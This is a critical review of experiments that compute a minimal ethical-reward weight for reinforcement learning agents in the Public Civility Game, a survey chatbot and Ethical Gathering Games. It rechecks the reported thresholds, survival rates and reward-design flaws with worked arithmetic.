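| Test | Year | Setting | Source of the weight | Weight | Learner |
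|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Civility Game | 2021, 2022 | One learner on a small grid | Convex hull | 0.71 | Q-learning |
| Survey chatbot | 2022 | One learner in a game of Pong | Convex hull | 0.5 | Q-learning |
| Ethical Gathering Game, small | 2023 | Two agents, 18,432 states | One hull per agent | 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9 | Q-learning |
| Ethical Gathering Game, large | 2025 | Five agents, 16 × 32 cells | Crossing points | 2.6 | Neural networks |
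| Ethical Gathering Game, large | 2025 | Five agents, over 10⁶⁴ states | Binary search | 2.5 and 1.72 | Neural networks |

### The Public Civility Game

The civility game was first used in 2020 to test hand-set rewards with two agents learning at the same time. Rodríguez Soto reports that they always took the garbage to the bin and never threw it at each other. In 2021, a single-agent version replaced the hand-set numbers with a computed weight. The conference paper reports that a Q-learning agent with a weight of 0.71 learned to take the garbage to the bin on the way to its goal.

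In the 2022 journal article, the agent had a discount factor of 0.7 and a learning rate of 0.8, so each new experience replaced 80% of the old estimate. It usually took the action it rated highest and sometimes a random one. Training lasted 5,000 iterations, and within 1,500 episodes the agent's values settled at 0.59 for the individual reward and 2.4 for the ethical one. These are the values of the binning policy in the 2021 version.

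The run apparently used a weight of 0.71 and the older rewards of ±10 rather than the article's weight of 7.1 and rewards of ±1. The article also calls the game deterministic, although agent R has a 50% chance of standing still at the start.

That random move would have caused trouble at a learning rate of 0.8. With rewards of ±10 and a weight of 0.71, throwing the garbage scores −2.43 if it hits R and 4.67 if it misses. Even if every earlier throw had hit, one miss would raise the estimate for throwing to 0.8 × 4.67 − 0.2 × 2.43 = 3.25. The agent scores only 2.29 for using the bin, so it would keep throwing garbage until it hit R. The run therefore probably used the predictable R of 2021 as well as the old rewards.

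Q-learning provably finds the optimum in such a game, and by the embedding theorem the optimum is to use the bin. The run could therefore have exposed only a mistake in the model, the arithmetic or the program, or a lead too small to learn in the time available. It did show that a lead of 0.024 is large enough for this learner. The two papers describe training only at a weight of 0.71. Training agents on both sides of each threshold would have been a more demanding check. At 0.69, waiting scores 2.27 and using the bin 2.24, so the agent should learn to wait. At 0.2, it should learn to throw.

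### A chatbot outside the grid

Rodríguez Soto reprints results for a survey chatbot that Roselló-Marín and colleagues built in 2022. It learned by Q-learning over 1,000 games of Pong with a simulated player. Compared with a chatbot that had only the individual reward, it asked far fewer questions during play, asked most of its questions in menus, and received valid answers to a larger share. The larger share follows from how the researchers programmed the player, who gives a valid answer at most 63% of the time during play and at least 66% in the menus after the first. A chatbot that waits for those later menus was therefore bound to do better. In the starting menu the player never gives a valid answer. The norms there penalise the chatbot both for asking a question that gets no valid answer and for waiting while the player is idle, so it breaks a norm whatever it does. No policy can meet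 the journal article's requirement of zero violations, and the designer has to settle for the smallest possible penalty, as in the 2021 definition. Testing whether the chatbot has learned when people mind being interrupted would require human players.

### Two agents and a donation box

In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar created the Ethical Gathering Game by adding a survival threshold and a donation box to the Gathering Game, a standard test of how learning agents behave towards one another. They wanted the agents to learn beneficence, or doing good to others.

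In this version, two agents move on a 4-by-3 grid, and apples grow in three of the cells. An empty apple cell regrows its apple with a probability of 0.05 per step if nobody is standing on it. Each agent needs 10 apples. If both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. An agent can move, stand still, donate an apple to the box, or take one out.

The rewards are:

- *Individual:* −1 for every step with fewer than 10 apples, +1 for every apple gathered and −1 for every apple donated.
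- *Ethical:* +0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for taking from the box with 10 or more apples already in hand.

With a box that holds five apples, the full game has more than 5 million states. The agents use a coarser view with 18,432 states. Each agent sees both positions and the apple cells, but it knows only whether it has no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus, and it sees the box's contents at four similar levels. This makes Q-learning practical but departs somewhat from the theory. An agent can't tell one apple from nine, so it can't predict when it will reach 10, and the process it sees isn't quite an MDP.

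A second learner complicates the computation of the weight, because each agent's environment now includes the other agent. The designers dealt with this by holding one agent's behaviour fixed while they solved the problem for the other:

1. Let the other agent stand still, and find each agent's ethical-optimal policy with lexicographic value iteration.
2. Make the other agent follow its policy from step 1, compute the partial hull of the resulting MDP, and find the minimal weight.
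3. Use the larger of the two weights for both agents.

For step 2 they used Optimistic Linear Support instead of CHVI.

The procedure is sound if each agent has a *dominant* ethical policy, meaning one that is best for it whatever the other agent does. In that case, it doesn't matter that the other agent stood still in step 1, and agents that learn separately can still reach the ethical outcome. The designers argued informally that their game satisfies this condition. The argument is convincing for the choice between donating and keeping an apple, because the reward for donating doesn't depend on what the other agent does at that moment. It is weaker for movement, because the best apple to walk towards depends on where the other agent is heading.

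With a box for five apples, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other 1.6, so the designers used 2.6. With boxes for one and 15 apples, the weights were 2.2 and 1.9. Each computation took about an hour, and training the agents took another 24 hours.

Each agent learned by its own Q-learning for 60,000 episodes, and the two then played 50 test games of 400 steps with each box. With only the individual reward, the less efficient agent failed to survive in 60% of the games. With the weighted ethical reward, both agents survived every game. The efficient agent gathered 10 apples for itself and then donated its surplus, while the other took apples from the box until it had enough and later donated some of its own. Survival in all 50 games is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

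The designers also tried lexicographic learners, which donated and survived too, but the efficient one finished with five fewer apples on average than its weighted counterpart. Neither kind of learner has a convergence guarantee when several agents learn at once, so the comparison may not carry over to other games.

### What the survival rates could not reveal

The thresholds can be checked by hand against the reward rules. Donating an apple costs 1 and earns 0.7 of ethical reward, so the weight must exceed 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 before donating pays at all. Donating promptly takes a higher weight. Suppose an agent with a surplus is one step from another apple. It can donate and then gather, or gather and then donate, and both orders leave it in the same situation after two steps. With the game's discount factor of 0.8, the values are:

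| Order | Individual value | Ethical value |
|---|---|---|
| Donate, then gather | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Gather, then donate | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

The threshold is 0.4 / 0.14 = 2.86 for any discount factor below 1, whenever the box has plenty of room and the other agent isn't about to interfere. The weights for the two larger boxes, 2.6 and 1.9, are both below this threshold, so an agent that maximised its total reward would gather first in these situations. Its policy would not be ethical, since the definition of an ethical policy covers every state.

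This may have happened because the designers compared the policies only from the start of the game. An agent needs many steps to collect a surplus, and with a discount factor of 0.8, a reward 50 steps away counts for about a hundred-thousandth of its size. The mistake is harmless here because nobody dies when a donation arrives one step late, but that also means a test that measures survival can't detect it.

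The size of the bonus also affects the agent's behaviour, contrary to the designers' statement that any other positive bonus, such as 2.34, would lead to the same ethical behaviour because the computed weight adjusts to the scale. Once the box is full, an agent with a surplus can take an apple out for a penalty of 1 and put it back on the next step for a bonus. With a bonus of 0.7, the ethical value of doing this is −1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44, so the agent loses ethical reward. With a bonus of 2.34, the value is −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87. An agent that maximised its ethical reward would then move the same apple in and out of the box for the rest of the game, and a larger weight would only strengthen the incentive.

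This environment has no ethical policy. Earning the most praise requires taking apples out of the full box, which breaks the norm, so no policy reaches the best total for both praise and penalties. The same is true with a bonus of 0.7. The behaviour the designers wanted still has the highest sum of the two rewards, but only because they happened to make the penalty larger than the bonus.

### Five agents on the full-sized map

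Q-learning with a table is impractical on the original Gathering Game map, which has 16 by 32 cells. Two papers from 2025 replaced the table with neural networks, so the proof that the agents reach the desired behaviour no longer applies.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, put five agents on this map. Each agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it and needs 15 apples. The box holds 10. Two agents always succeed when they try to pick up an apple, and the other three often fail.

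They found the weight with a method close to the crossing method for a single agent. They trained a reference policy with a deliberately large weight of 10, then trained the agents again with a weight of 0. For each agent, they calculated the weight at which its totals under the two policies tie. They took the largest of these weights, added a small margin and trained once more. The largest weight came from one of the efficient agents. By not donating, it had gained 39.32 in individual reward and lost 15.61 in ethical reward, so its tie weight was 2.52, and the next weight to try was 2.6. Under the reference policy, this agent had earned enough ethical reward for about 22 donations, so each donation reduced its individual reward by about 1.8 points. Giving the apple away accounts for one point, and the rest presumably came from time it could have spent gathering.

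The next training run closely matched the reference policy, so the search ended there. The returns in the table are summed over all five agents, where an agent's return is the reward it collects in an episode.

| Weight | Episodes in which all five survive | Ethical return | Individual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.81 | −1,715 |
| 2.6 | 100% | 37.41 | −1,142 |
| 10 | 100% | 36.72 | −1,223 |

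Individual returns are negative because an agent loses a point for every step it spends below 15 apples. At a weight of 2.6, the agents made no forbidden withdrawals from the box in 1,000 episodes. The procedure took three training runs of 40 million steps each, about a quarter of what the binary search needed.

With five agents, the formula compares two situations that differ in every agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show what one agent would gain by changing its own behaviour alone. It gives only a plausible guess, which the next training run has to confirm.

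In the other 2025 paper, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues used the binary search on a harder version. Each agent needs 40 apples in a 500-step season, and the box holds 15. An efficient agent has an 85% chance of picking up an apple, and an inefficient one has a 15% chance.

The researchers then used a different algorithm to train new agents with the weights the search had found, 2.5 for two efficient agents and 1.72 for four. During the search, the agents had shared a network that evaluated their situation from everyone's observations. The new agents learned independently, each with its own networks. The weights still worked, though they could easily have failed with the second algorithm. This supports the claim that other people's agents would learn ethical behaviour in the weighted environment, but both algorithms belong to the same family, and the weights might have failed with an unrelated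 one.

| Agents | All five survive, two efficient agents | All five survive, four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| New agents with the computed weight | 100% | 98% |
| Agents without the ethical reward | 10% | 66% |

Unlike the civility experiments, the search also provides evidence from below the threshold. The agents fell short of the reference policy at a weight of 2.34 in the first version and at 1.56 in the second. However, the search locates the threshold only to within its tolerance.

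### Who benefits from the donations

In the version with four efficient agents, the fifth agent's average individual return was −7.93 under the reference policy and −18.10 among the new agents. It still survived almost every time, but the lower return suggests that it spent longer below the survival threshold. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the others.

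The paper describes the new agents as earning better individual returns than the reference policy, but on average only the efficient ones do. The five agents' total return fell from 67.2 to 60.4 in this version and from 29.1 to 24.0 in the version with two efficient agents.

The ethical reward doesn't reflect the loss because it counts donations, not their effect on the agents that need them. In the version with four efficient agents, the total ethical return even rose slightly, from 29.05 to 29.25. A designer who cared about how long the weakest agent stays in danger would have to include that in the reward, since the search for a weight can only reflect what the reward measures.

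### Weights larger than needed

In both large tests, agents had lower individual returns at weights far above the minimum, even though all sufficient weights have the same optimal policies. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues observed this at weights of 5 or more, which barely improved the agents' ethical returns. In the companion paper, all five agents had lower individual returns at a weight of 10 than at 2.6. Their combined individual return was 81 points, or 7%, lower, and their total ethical return was also slightly lower.

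Two explanations are possible. The first is that the computed weights are too small for strictly ethical behaviour, in which case a larger weight changes the optimal policy. An agent that is certain to pick up the next apple needs a weight above 2.86 to donate first, and one that succeeds 85% of the time needs a weight above (1 + 0.85) / 0.7 = 2.64. Donating sooner would lower the individual return and slightly raise the ethical return, as in the first paper.

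The second explanation is imperfect learning. It fits the companion paper better, since the ethical return there did not rise. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that large rewards can destabilise neural network training and lead agents to neglect their own goals. The effect appeared at two to four times the computed weight. The estimate for the civility game, that an imperfect learner does best at two to ten times the minimum weight, evidently doesn't apply to these learners.

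### One group's tests

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar co-authored all five tests, and each team chose the ethical rewards for its own test. The experiments with one learner mainly check that a program produces the result a theorem already predicts. The large games are stronger evidence for the method, because no theorem ensured that either search would find a working weight. However, their settings favoured the method, because Mayoral-Macau and colleagues chose them so that the inefficient agents could not survive without help and everyone could survive with it. The high survival rates therefore show that agents will donate if the reward for it is large enough, but not that a bonus for each donated apple is a good account of beneficence.

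The authors have published code for the civility game, the chatbot, and both the 2023 and binary-search versions of the gathering game, so other researchers can check much of this work. Neufeld, who is outside this group, tested a weight of the same form in a Pac-Man experiment, and the weighted agent still ate ghosts it could have avoided.

Suitable test environments are also scarce. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that researchers will have to build games for several learning agents with ethical objectives, because none exist yet. They planned to start with an ethical version of another well-known game, in which agents have to clean up a shared environment.
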